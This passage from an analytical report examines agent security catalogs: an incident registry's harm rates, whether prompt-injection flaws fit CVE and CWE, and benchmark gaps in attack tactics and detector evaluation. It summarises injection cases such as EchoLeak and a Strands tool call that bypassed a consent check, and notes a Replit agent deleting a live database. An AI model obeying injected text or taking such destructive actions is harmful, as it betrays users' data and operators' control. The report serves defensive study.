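The exceptions show why the registry needs both fields. Eighteen attacks or attempts in the wild caused no recorded harm, while one research demonstration caused harm because the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 users who hadn't agreed to take part.

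Of the registry's 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realized harm. But the registry also includes physical robots and vehicles, cases in which a person acted on an AI's answer, and attacks on AI systems that didn't themselves act. Kumar and colleagues therefore focus on the 336 records in which a generative system acted, of which 81 (24%) involved realized harm. Of those 81, 34 had no attacker, so a catalog limited to adversaries would omit a large part of the recorded harm.

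#### How one website changes the result

The 24% is not a failure rate, and it depends heavily on who publishes. The largest single source is embracethered.com, the site where Rehberger published the attacks on ChatGPT's memory. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the share without it, and then without the ten largest sources:

| Records counted | Total | Realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases in which a generative system acted | 336 | 81 | 24% |
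| Without embracethered.com | 261 | 81 | 31% |
| Without the ten largest sources | 166 | 67 | 40% |

Removing Rehberger's site takes away 75 records, none of which involves realized harm. The share of records with realized harm therefore rises from 24% to above 29%, although the amount of harm is unchanged. The new figure is outside the usual 95% interval for the 24%, which runs from 20% to 29% and treats the records as independent. Kumar and colleagues also calculated an interval that keeps records from the same site together, and it runs from 15% to 38%.

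Most of the difference in realized harm between assistants and fully autonomous systems in the registry seems to come from how the cases came to be published. Among the 336 cases, the share with realized harm is 8% for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems. But only seven of the 83 assistant cases came from attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, compared with 33 of the 59 fully autonomous cases. Most of the assistant cases are flaws that researchers reported before anyone was hurt. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry so that every group had the same mix of routes to publication, the shares became 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems, though some of the groups are too small for a reliable adjustment.

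There are other reasons for caution. A second person checked every label but could see the original one, so we don't know how often two people would agree independently. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. They flagged 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent had acted. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't establish whether a safeguard worked, so we can't use the registry to test OWASP's defense effect either.

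#### Existence and frequency

These limits hardly matter for showing that a kind of failure can happen. If its source is accurate, the Replit record alone is enough to show that a coding agent can delete a live database without an attacker.

Frequency is a different problem. Suppose that agents carry out *N* tasks, that a share *p* of these end in harm, and that a share *r* of the harmful cases become public and reach the registry. The expected number of records is then:

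*n* = *N* × *p* × *r*

The registry supplies only *n*, the number of records, which is 81 for harm caused by generative systems that took actions. Nobody knows *N*, the number of tasks, or *r*, the share of harmful cases that reach the registry. If there were a billion tasks and 1% of harmful cases reached the registry, the failure rate would be about 8 in a million. If only 0.1% did, the rate would be about 81 in a million. One record can also cover a whole campaign, so *n* can undercount the harmful cases.

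If two risks arise in the same tasks, comparing their recorded incidents cancels out the unknown number of tasks, but not the difference in how likely each risk's incidents are to be published. A false answer that embarrasses an airline may reach the newspapers, while a company may quietly fix a flaw that let an injection expose its own files. Twice as many records of misinformation as of injection could mean that misinformation is more common, or only that it is publicized more often.

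A catalog can reasonably admit a new class after one well-documented demonstration on a realistic system, as long as the catalog states the evidence and the class calls for a different defense. Requiring harm first would have excluded 255 of the registry's 336 cases in which a generative system acted, including EchoLeak. Ranking classes by frequency requires knowing how many attacks were tried, including those that failed. Complete results from a testing company that ran the same attacks on a thousand deployed agents would be better evidence of how common a weakness is than another thousand incident records.

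## Whether agent flaws fit the rules of CVE and CWE

One good demonstration may justify a new category in a list of attacks, but a CVE number requires a flaw in a particular product, and a CWE label requires a mistake that caused the flaw. People who handle vulnerabilities disagree about whether agent failures fit either system.

Some want to extend both CVE and CWE. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* recommends building new standards for AI vulnerabilities into trusted systems such as CVE. Companies already have scanners, repair schedules and contracts that refer to CVE numbers, and they would have to duplicate all three for a second set of numbers.

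Others think AI failures need their own equivalent of CVE. Keller, who works for the security company Zafran, points out in *No CVE, no problem* that an ordinary vulnerability report assumes a defect with a clear cause, steps that reproduce it, a list of affected versions and a vendor responsible for fixing it. But an AI system can give different answers to the same prompt, and the fault may lie in the model, the retrieved data, the tools or the configuration. Keller warns that without a common register, these findings are scattered across blogs and advisories, and scanners have no list of flaws to check for.

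### Three assumptions behind a CVE number

The rules for CNAs, the organizations that assign CVE numbers, are more flexible than Keller's list suggests. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also includes "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy, which could cover much of what language models do. The rules also bar a CNA from granting or refusing a number only because a product uses AI. A revised edition, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on August 25 with the same main headings.

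#### An identifiable product and version

A CVE record has to name at least one affected product, and the 2024 rules let a CNA identify it by version or date. Identifying the version is easy for a model that people download as a file. But a company that hosts a model can change it overnight, so customers may not know which version they used last week. Dates partly solve this, because customers could check what their agents did while the flaw was open, even when they have nothing to install, as with EchoLeak.

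The CVE rules depend on the vendor to disclose a flaw. The 2024 rules recommend disclosure and a CVE number if a flaw could cause significant harm or if other people need to act, which leaves room for judgment. The vendor often gets the first chance to assign the number. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or stays silent for 72 hours, a higher-level organization in the program decides. If the flaw isn't public, the person who reported it has to go through a dispute process.

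A flaw that all language models share is harder to number. The 2024 rules cover products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions. If there is a secure way to use those functions, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own number, but if there isn't, one number covers them all. A CNA that isn't sure should assign separate numbers.

For prompt injection, the number of CVE numbers to assign depends on whether developers can use a language model securely. Suppose 500 companies build email assistants on the same model, and all 500 leak private messages. Someone who thinks a careful developer could have prevented the leak, for example by blocking outside images, would assign up to 500 CVE numbers. Someone who thinks no precaution is enough would assign one, and an administrator couldn't tell from it which assistants had a fix. The first view seems better for agents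 that leak data or take harmful actions, because developers can limit both even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

#### A reproducible fault

A CNA needs "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, so an attack doesn't have to work every time. Ordinary software also has faults that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. An unreliable attack can still be dangerous, because the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

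1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a success rate of 2%, an attacker who sends 100 emails has an 87% chance of getting through at least once.

Randomness also makes a repair hard to verify. If the repair did nothing and the attack still succeeds 2% of the time, a tester who tries it 20 times has a 67% chance of seeing no successes. It would take 149 tries to bring that chance below 5%. A vendor that declares a version fixed after a few tries may therefore be wrong.

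CVE also has to distinguish a fault from a defense that sometimes misses an attack. Under the 2024 rules, getting past a detector normally isn't a vulnerability unless the product explicitly claims, for example, to detect a specific pattern. Keller reports that CVE's AI working group reached a similar early conclusion about prompt injection: an injection that only evades detection generally wouldn't get a CVE number, but one that exposes personal data could. By that test, EchoLeak qualified for a number because it allowed data theft, and getting past Microsoft's filter would not have been enough.

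#### An owner who can fix it

A CNA can assign a CVE ID to a flaw even if nobody has fixed it. People disagree more about whether the flaw is in the model or in the software around it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* attributes nearly all such flaws to the application or to the framework, the software that loads and runs the model. NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker uses crafted queries to extract a database's contents one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the mistake is in the application that let the queries through.

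Before giving a model a CVE number, NVIDIA would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violated a security property, and whether a number would help that model's users find and fix the problem. For attacks that work on models in general, such as getting them to reveal training data, NVIDIA answers no to both. Its one exception is a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, because the harmful behavior then belongs to one identifiable file.

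This argument uses only the first part of CVE's definition and leaves out behaviors that violate a security policy. Suppose a vendor promises that its model won't follow instructions in retrieved documents, and one release follows them far more often than the last. Customers would reasonably want a CVE number for that release. In most cases, though, NVIDIA's approach assigns the number to the part that can be repaired. An application's developer can remove a permission right away, while the model's maker can usually only make an attack less likely to work.

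### CVE's draft guidance on AI

CVE's AI working group has dealt with these questions since August 2024. The CVE Program (2025) reported in January that the group's survey on what should get a CVE number had produced "surprisingly mixed results". On February 18, the group published a blog post about AI-related vulnerabilities on the CVE Program's website. By late May, a longer guidance document was circulating, and the CVE Program was planning tags to identify AI-related records.

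The group also wrote a playbook for organizations that release products with AI. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the board discussed a draft on October 1. The draft covered problems such as prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files, and the group emphasized that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. The board hadn't decided whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. Participants also raised the need for precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit, and they broadly supported adding case studies to the CVE website.

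The CVE Program does not appear to have published a final version of the playbook by early December 2026. CWE still cited the February 2025 blog post when it released a set of AI entries in April 2026. The CVE Program's forum on AI in July 2026 was about the flaws that AI tools find in other software, and the large number of reports of such flaws may have delayed the playbook.

For now, CNAs have to rely on their own judgment. Under the 2024 rules, a CNA that can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign a CVE number anyway, so that people can identify and discuss the problem.

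### Two prompt injections with fixes

CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a public database from Luxembourg, lists a flaw in GitLab, where developers store code and track tasks. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a task or bug report). GitLab fixed the leak in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2.

The second record, from 2026, concerns Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's set of tools for building agents. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes the flaw. One tool runs Python code and has a safeguard that asks a person for consent. A crafted prompt could make the agent call this tool through another one, "batch", with a setting that bypassed the safeguard, which let the attacker run code on the agent's host machine. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5.

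Both records cover a named product with a list of versions and an owner who fixed the flaw. Amazon's case is especially encouraging for people who want to extend CVE, because a developer can protect a consent check without making any model better at recognizing attacks.

The label on Amazon's record is less convincing. Both records are labeled CWE-1427, prompt injection, but the mistake in Amazon's software was arguably that a model's tool call could switch off a check meant for a person. That resembles CWE-862, "Missing Authorization". The labeler may have named the attack instead of the weakness.

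A record doesn't always lead to a repair. The one for REMS, the monitoring product whose assistant revealed its hidden instructions, lists all versions through 1.0.0 as affected and names no fixed version. The CWE-1427 label is also still rare, with only 29 flaws listed in CIRCL's copy of the CWE entry by late 2026.

### CWE's entries for AI

In July 2024 CWE added CWE-1426, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output". It covers products that don't adequately check whether a generative model's output fits their security, content or privacy policies. In November it added CWE-1427, which covers the model's input.

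One attack can involve both mistakes. In EchoLeak, the malicious email entered the prompt, and the answer contained an image address with the stolen data. Either better separation of the input or a check on the output might have stopped the theft. A record with only one of the labels therefore leaves out a place where a developer could have acted.

According to Cisco, which helps lead CWE's working group on AI, anyone can suggest such an entry through GitHub. The group discusses whether the suggestion is within scope, and an accepted suggestion becomes a formal entry with a definition, examples and possible consequences.

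In April 2026, CWE version 4.20 added a view for AI, CWE-1448, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. It contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses that CWE had at the time. Only four are specific to AI: CWE-1426, CWE-1427, CWE-1039 (recognition systems that can be fooled by altered images or sounds) and CWE-1434 (model settings that cause too many errors). The other 13 are ordinary weaknesses that often occur in AI products, such as running outside input as code or failing to check authorization.

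One of the 13 is CWE-250, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". The view lists another name for it, "Excessive Agency", which is OWASP's heading for agents with too much power. OWASP's heading thus has a counterpart in ordinary software, though not an exact one, because the heading also covers tools that the agent doesn't need.

Labelers can't assign the view's own number to a flaw. According to the view's notes, it is still difficult to tell common AI attacks from the weaknesses behind them. Amazon's record is an example of this difficulty. In September 2026, CWE started a group that brings together its work on software, hardware and AI, partly to make root-cause labels more accurate.

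### Prompt injection as a kind of command injection

CWE classifies CWE-1427 as a special case of CWE-77, command injection, which is the label Microsoft first gave EchoLeak. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that prompt injection is not like SQL injection, a close relative of command injection. If the agency is right, CWE's classification could mislead developers about the remedy.

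Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the user's data separately, so the database never reads the data as part of the command. Cisco notes that AI systems generally don't keep control and data apart. CWE recommends checking user input for special markup, which can help against a forged system tag but not against an email that asks in plain English for a copy of the user's files. The CWE entry's title, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", implies that the input can be properly neutralized, but according to its description, a model often has no way to recognize malicious text.

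One possible reply, from the notes to CWE's AI view, is that CWE sorts most weaknesses by insecure behavior, whether the cause is design, code, configuration or data. The distinction between control and data may therefore matter less in CWE than it does to AI researchers. In both command injection and prompt injection, outside text changes what a component does.

This is a reasonable defense of the placement as a classification, but it doesn't help a developer who reads "command injection", adds a filter and considers the problem solved. CWE 5.0 allows notes on the link between two entries, so MITRE could keep the placement and add a warning that filtering the input is not enough and that the developer also needs to limit what the model can do.

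NVIDIA's comparison with SQL injection is compatible with the British agency's objection. NVIDIA uses the comparison to argue that the application is responsible, which can be true even if its developer has no complete fix.

### Old weaknesses in new products

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, measured how often flaws in AI software involve a language model. They took 230 open-source components from huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software, and looked them up in three vulnerability databases, which yielded 2,888 flaws after duplicates were removed. Five security researchers independently labeled each flaw, then discussed and settled their disagreements.

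Of the 2,888 flaws, 2,772 were judged to be unrelated to language models. Among the remaining 116 flaws, 41 can be exploited only if a model is involved. The other 75 are in software that uses language models, but an attacker can exploit them without the model. For example, an attacker could write files in Open WebUI, a chat interface, by sending an ordinary request.

The CWE labels of the 75 look much like those of other software. Common ones include path traversal (reaching files outside a permitted folder), cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page) and resource exhaustion. The 41 are more concentrated. Four labels for injection, covering code, SQL, commands and injection in general, account for 65.9% of them, or 27 flaws. Ma and colleagues also sorted the 41 by what happens to the model's output:

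| What happens to the model's output | Example | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| The software runs it as code or a formula | LangChain's math tool | 20 |
| The software runs it as a database query | LlamaIndex | 7 |
| It selects a tool or supplies the tool's inputs | mcp-markdownify-server | 7 |
| The software displays it as a page or message | ChuanhuChatGPT | 4 |
| A program parses it or passes it on | vLLM's tool-call parser | 3 |

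CWE labels don't show these differences well, because a flaw can be labeled code injection whether a person or a model wrote the code. But nearly all the mechanisms are familiar. A program trusted outside text and ran, displayed or acted on it, and the new part is that a model produced the text.

The repairs were also in ordinary software. In LlamaIndex, a model could write a database command that created files wherever the attacker wanted. An AI repair tool's fix rejected queries containing dangerous words such as "attach", so it also blocked harmless queries. The project's developers instead made the database block the dangerous operation itself. To test such repairs, Ma and colleagues replayed the same examples of malicious model output each time, so the results didn't vary. This largely removes the problem of the model's randomness when the fault is in the code that handles its output.

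The 41 flaws that involve a model were harder to repair than the other 75. The median correct patch changed 43 lines for the first group and 14 for the second. Across 20 combinations of AI models and repair tools, the average success rate was about 26% for the first group and 37% for the second. An owner who can fix a flaw that involves a model may therefore need longer to do it.

The dataset supports extending CVE and CWE, but its sources bias it toward that conclusion. Ma and colleagues started from flaws already recorded in vulnerability databases, which excluded failures that didn't qualify for a record. They also studied only open-source components, which leaves out hosted products such as Copilot. The results show that many AI flaws fit the existing system but give no estimate of how many don't. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) similarly distinguishes flaws in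 the AI supply chain from attacks on AI itself, but it too uses records from the CVE list.

### Separate registers and scores

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is one alternative. Keller describes it as a taxonomy of AI failures at different stages of development, and says that no current effort is a universal register. Keller advises companies to keep their own lists of AI weaknesses that lack CVE numbers and match them to OWASP or ATLAS. Such a list is useful inside one company, but if ten companies each keep one, the same flaw may have ten names, which is the problem CVE was created to solve in 1999.

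Some AI specialists have joined CVE instead of building a rival catalog. Williams (2026) reports in *Cloud Security Alliance launches AI risk initiative* that the alliance gained authority to issue CVE numbers within a limited scope. The tags that CVE's working group planned in 2025 would also let anyone extract a list of AI flaws without maintaining a second register.

*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reports that CISA, which sponsors CVE, told US federal agencies in August that CVE is not a comprehensive list of vulnerabilities and that they should also fix those it leaves out. An agency that finds its AI agent leaking documents therefore shouldn't wait for a CVE number before fixing the flaw.

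Standard severity scores also fit agents poorly. OWASP has a separate scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and its 2026 list for LLM applications includes a mapping to it. The record for DeepSeek-Reasonix, the coding tool that followed instructions in a project's files, gives 7.5, 6.3 and 5.3 under three versions of the standard scale, but none of these scores can reflect what each user allows the tool to do. An injection that is a nuisance when the agent can only read a test project becomes a serious breach when the agent can change a company's live software. A score for agents should therefore start from the agent's permissions, which the customer often knows better than the vendor.

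A separate register makes the most sense for failures that CVE can't usefully number, such as the Replit deletion, which had no attacker, and the tendency to obey injected text, which isn't specific to one product. For that tendency, the register could record how often a named model followed a fixed set of injected instructions on a given date. Buyers could compare the rates, and a vendor could show an improvement without having to claim that the flaw was gone.

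## Whether gaps in catalogs become gaps in defenses

If a company tests its agents against OWASP's headings, buys products advertised as covering ATLAS techniques, and shows its auditor the codes from both catalogs, it has little reason to look for an attack that neither one names. If many companies work this way, attacks missing from both catalogs will also lack tests and defenses, and adding them to a catalog would help.

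Catalogs and defenses may instead share gaps because the people who produce them read the same research. An attack that few researchers study may be missing from both, without either gap causing the other. Adding a heading for that attack to a catalog would then change little until someone did the research.

Most of the evidence comes from audits of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests for comparing models or defenses. An audit can show that a benchmark leaves something out, but it usually can't show why.

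### What public benchmarks leave out

Iyer and colleagues compared three major benchmarks with their 24-cell matrix of attackers' targets and bypassed defenses. They read each benchmark's documentation, matched its attacks to their taxonomy and looked up the cells:

| Benchmark | Size | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18 attack methods, 510 harmful behaviors | Four, all for bypassing safety training, two of them only partly |
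| InjecAgent | 1,054 cases | Two: indirect injection for hijacking and for theft |
| AgentDojo | 629 cases | The same two as InjecAgent |

The three benchmarks cover at most six cells, or 25% of the matrix. HarmBench shares no cells with the other two. Those two do overlap, although Iyer and colleagues write that the three have no cells in common. Three further benchmarks (AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) add no cells. None of the six benchmarks covers attacks that disrupt a service or manipulate a model's inner workings.

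Attacks in the untested cells can be severe. One published attack made models use up to 46 times as many tokens, the units of text they process, while still answering correctly. Another reduced a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. On one set of harmful requests, an attack on a model's inner workings succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 69% for GCG, an attack that HarmBench includes.

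The 25% figure gives every cell the same weight. If we count the 507 specific attack categories instead, about 80% fall in cells that the benchmarks cover. Iyer and colleagues reject this measure because a cell may contain many categories only because it has been studied more. That is a fair objection, but counting cells doesn't measure danger either, and a different matrix would give a different percentage. The empty row for service disruption is a more robust result because regrouping the columns couldn't fill it, though companies may have private tests that cover service disruption.

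#### Tactics against a live defense

Damianakis and Psounis classified the wording of attacks in benchmarks using their six classes of attack construction. They counted a class as present if at least 5% of a benchmark's attack templates used it. By this measure, four agent benchmarks that researchers often use to evaluate defenses contain only two to four classes. ASB and InjecAgent have instruction manipulation and structural spoofing. AgentDojo and AgentDyn add social engineering and obfuscation, though obfuscation appears in only four templates across the two. None of the four benchmarks uses scenario framing, such as role-play.

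The team then compared 13 benchmarks with LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. The assistant had several defenses, and competitors could revise their attacks after seeing them fail. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one template can use several classes:

| Class | Benchmarks (4,663 templates) | Competition (sample of 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
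| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |

The difference in obfuscation is too large to be explained by which benchmarks the team included. ASB supplied 2,000 of the benchmark templates but almost none of the obfuscation. Excluding ASB raises the benchmark figure only to about 9%.

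A filter or a model trained to resist injections could therefore do well on these benchmarks partly because their attacks rarely disguise the instruction. The problem is smaller for a design that restricts what an agent can do with outside data, since the restriction applies however the attacker words the text.

The competition figures count attempts, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a similar contest achieved their goal. The setting probably influenced the tactics too, because disguising a message is an obvious way to try to get past a text filter. Only one of the 13 real attacks that Damianakis and Psounis examined used obfuscation, or two counting a documented variant. They caution that this sample is small and leans toward systems connected to tools.

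They recommend that benchmark makers publish the share of each class and include attacks from people facing a live defense. Both would help, especially for testing filters. We can't tell from the evidence how much obfuscation a typical company should expect.

#### Failures that no attacker caused

Kumar and colleagues compared InjecAgent with the incidents in their registry. InjecAgent pairs each of 17 user tools with each of 62 attacker cases, for a total of 1,054 tests. In every test, a tool's response contains an attacker's instruction.

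The registry sorts incidents into 12 attack surfaces, or kinds of system. InjecAgent's cases correspond to three of these: enterprise assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). None corresponds to memory stores or systems with several agents. Matching cases to surfaces involves some interpretation, because all the tests run in one generic framework and, taken literally, would cover a single surface.

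InjecAgent also includes no cases like the registry's 92 failures without an adversary. Those 92 include failures of physical robots and vehicles, which nobody would expect in a test of language models with tools, so a fairer comparison is with the 38 cases in which a generative system acted, 34 of which caused harm.

InjecAgent is designed to test indirect injection, so it reasonably leaves out accidents. That omission becomes a gap in defenses if a company takes a good score as evidence that an agent is safe to deploy. The Replit agent that deleted a database could have passed every InjecAgent test. To cover such failures, Kumar and colleagues suggest varying an agent's workload, permissions and starting conditions without adding text from an attacker.

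### One label and several defenses

Chu makes a more direct charge against catalogs, which is that a broad heading can lead a designer to the wrong defense. Chu gave five documented attacks their closest OWASP label. For each one, Chu then compared the defense that the label suggests with the defense suggested by the Layered Attack Surface Model, which sorts attacks by the component they reach. Four of the attacks form two pairs with a shared label:

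| Attack | OWASP label (2023) | Defense suggested by the label | Defense suggested by the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email theft through the Postmark tool | Insecure Plugin Design | Audit packages and check tool descriptions | Verify the tool before the agent loads it |
| Code execution through project files in GitHub Copilot | Insecure Plugin Design | Audit and sign packages | Isolate what tools return and mark it as untrusted |
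| Jailbreak that spreads between agents | Prompt Injection | Train each agent for safety and filter content | Authenticate messages and use different models |
| Meaningless suffix found by automated search | Prompt Injection | Filter odd-looking text | Train the model against such suffixes |

The fifth attack poisons a store of documents. Chu's caption also lists it under prompt injection, but the table labels it "Training Data Poisoning".

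The point of the examples is sensible, since a signed package gives little protection against instructions in a file that the agent opens later. But Chu concludes that labels cause companies to put controls in the wrong place, and two pairs of attacks can't establish that. Chu chose the examples, interpreted some of the labels and worked out what defense each label implied, without involving any actual designers. OWASP's entries also contain advice on defenses, so a designer who reads past the title gets more guidance than the table shows.

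The Copilot attack and the Postmark theft would no longer share a heading on OWASP's newer list for agents. The first fits "Unexpected Code Execution", and the second is a supply-chain risk. Grouping attacks under one heading can hide differences that matter to defenders, but a later edition can separate them.

### Attacks with a name but no test

Several of the audit results don't fit the explanation that tests are missing mainly because names are missing. If that were the main cause, attacks with a heading would usually have tests and attacks without one would not.

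OWASP put denial of service on its first LLM list in August 2023. Five of the six benchmarks in the audit by Iyer and colleagues came out the following year, and none tests for it. Neither NIST nor OWASP has a category for structural spoofing, but all four of the agent benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis singled out use it. HackAPrompt's 2023 list of techniques included obfuscation, which is still almost absent from ASB and InjecAgent.

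ATLAS doesn't cover accidents, but OWASP's list for agents does. That list came out after InjecAgent, so it couldn't have influenced the benchmark. But OWASP's list for LLMs already included "Excessive Agency", so there was a name for some of these failures when the benchmark was built.

The rival explanation fits some of the evidence better. In Iyer and colleagues' collection, 712 papers mention jailbreaking and 49 mention service disruption. Two recent surveys of attacks concentrate on the same parts of the matrix as the benchmarks. Chu finds that published defenses cluster where researchers have studied attacks, and that seven of the 28 combinations of layer and timing have no published defense. But Chu's collection is small and leaves out products that companies use without publishing anything about them.

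A lack of research can't explain every gap either, because three of Chu's seven undefended combinations contain documented attacks. Iyer and colleagues found 37 attacks in 25 papers for one untested cell, disrupting a service with plain instructions. Timing may explain some of this, since the benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024 and the disruption attacks with the most striking results came in 2025 and 2026.

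Another likely cause is that some attacks are hard to measure. Iyer and colleagues point out that the six benchmarks judge the content of a model's output, so a model that gives the right answer at 46 times the usual cost passes. A useful test would have to record tokens, delays and costs, and state how many requests the attacker can send. OWASP's list includes "Unbounded Consumption", but testers still have to build the tools to measure it. Tests of a model's inner workings need access that most outside researchers don't have.

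### An evaluation organized by OWASP's categories

Catalogs influence some research directly. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 sessions of an agent working with tools, including some in which the agent was attacked. For each session they kept the agent's transcript and the operating system's record of what its programs did, such as opening files or contacting other machines, to test whether the operating system's record helps detect attacks that the transcript misses.

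The team used OWASP's categories to sort the attacks into seven families. It then trained detectors on six families and tested them on the seventh to see whether they could detect an unfamiliar kind of attack. The definition of "unfamiliar" therefore depended partly on OWASP's categories.

The team also checked its attacks against 25 OWASP categories, ten from the 2025 LLM list and 15 from the earlier guide to agent threats. It represented 11 of them and covered three more in part. The abstract's figure of 14 includes the partial ones. The reasons for leaving out the other 11 were mostly practical:

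| Reason for the omission | OWASP categories |
|---|---|
| The attack happens during training or in the search index | Data and Model Poisoning; Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| The target is a person | Misinformation; Overwhelming Human-in-the-Loop; Human Manipulation |
| The experiment had only one agent | Agent Communication Poisoning; Rogue Agents; Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems |
| The experiment had no identity system | Identity Spoofing and Impersonation |
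| The team considered it a reliability problem | Cascading Hallucination Attacks |
| The team's attacks did not include it | System Prompt Leakage |

All 11 had names, but the experiment still left them out. The list made the omissions easy to report, and a reader can see at once that the results don't cover rogue agents. This is a benefit of catalogs even if they don't affect what people test.

King and colleagues count a category as represented if it has even one attack, and they don't claim to cover every variant OWASP describes, so a represented category may be tested only narrowly. A company would therefore be wrong to read "11 of 25" as 44% protection.

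The experiment does include resource exhaustion attacks, which are missing from the six benchmarks. OWASP's headings may have influenced this choice, but the paper doesn't establish whether they did. King and colleagues also report that an earlier benchmark, RedCode, at least partly covers resource exhaustion, so not every public benchmark has this gap.

#### Telling a detector what to look for

One part of the study comes closer to testing the causal claim. King and colleagues gave session records to three versions of the AI model Qwen and asked whether each session was malicious. One prompt only described the task, while the other also described kinds of attack, based on OWASP's concepts, with examples of the traces they leave.

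The team scored each model by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious session gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Without any labeled sessions to learn from, the models scored higher with the descriptions in all 18 comparisons. When the largest model used both records on the seven attack families, its score rose from 0.52 to 0.75 with the descriptions.

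In a second round, the prompt also contained 14 labeled sessions. In some tests these included the kind of attack the model had to detect, and in others they did not. Averaging over the three models and the three kinds of evidence (transcript, system record, or both) gives these gains from the descriptions:

| Labeled sessions in the prompt | Average gain in AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| From other attack families only | 0.08 |
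| From every attack family | 0.03 |

The descriptions helped most when the model had no example of the attack, as we would expect if a detector misses attacks that nobody has described to it. The rows use somewhat different sessions and examples, so the differences between them are only a rough guide.

The result doesn't show that OWASP's categories in particular made the difference, because the added text included specific clues, such as unexpected commands or access to stored passwords, and the basic prompt had nothing comparable. A list of clues written by someone who had never seen OWASP's work might have done just as well. The team also didn't test the detector with one description removed at a time, so we don't know whether a missing category makes a detector miss that category's attacks.

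### What companies do with the codes

A missing name can also matter when buyers and auditors check products against ATLAS or OWASP's lists, as some already do. A company that has filled in every row of a crosswalk can easily believe it is finished, and an attack without a row won't show up as a failure.

These habits are evidence that companies organize and advertise their work by category, but not that they would have tested more widely without the categories. A list can also draw attention to a risk that a company would otherwise have ignored, which is what OWASP intends.

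Older research on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog for ordinary computer systems, gives some idea of what to expect. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (2024), Virkud and colleagues compared detection rules from three products that watch computers for intrusions, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, with a public collection called Sigma. They found that many ATT&CK techniques can't be turned into detection rules. They also examined 37 threats that at least two of the products could detect, and found that the products didn't consistently give the same threat the same ATT&CK label.

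Two products can therefore claim to cover the same technique and protect against different things. The study concerned conventional software, but buyers of agent security products should probably expect the same problem with ATLAS codes. For the same reason, counting covered techniques is a poor way to measure a catalog's effect, and a better study would count the attacks that a product stops.

### A study that could separate the explanations

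The audits found gaps in public tests. To learn whether catalogs cause those gaps, researchers would need to compare what happens to an attack when it has a catalog heading and when it doesn't.

MITRE's monthly releases offer one opportunity. Researchers could take attacks that MITRE added to ATLAS on a known date and pair each with an unlisted attack that had received about as much research. They would then count the public tests for both groups in the year before and the year after. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

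| Group (invented) | Tests in the year before | Tests in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly listed attacks | 4 | 12 | +8 |
| Similar attacks without an entry | 4 | 9 | +5 |

Listed attacks gained eight tests and unlisted attacks gained five, so the estimated effect of listing is three tests. If catalogs and tests both followed research, the two groups should gain about the same number of tests. The comparison would be misleading if MITRE tends to add attacks just as interest in them starts to rise quickly.

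OWASP's votes could help with that problem. For example, researchers could compare candidates that narrowly passed the first vote for the 2025 list with those that narrowly failed, since practitioners were about equally worried about both. Each edition would have only a few such candidates, and OWASP merged some of them afterwards, so this comparison could support the first study but not replace it.

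An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could build an agent with several planted flaws and ask security teams to test it, giving each team a copy of a catalog with one heading removed at random. If teams found a flaw less often when its heading was missing, the missing heading would be the cause. The size of the difference would show how much experienced testers rely on the catalog.

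The same experiment is easier to run with AI detectors, since King and colleagues already have the recorded sessions and the written descriptions. They could replace the description of resource exhaustion, for example, with unrelated text of the same length. If the detectors then missed more resource exhaustion but caught other attacks as often as before, the missing description would be the cause.
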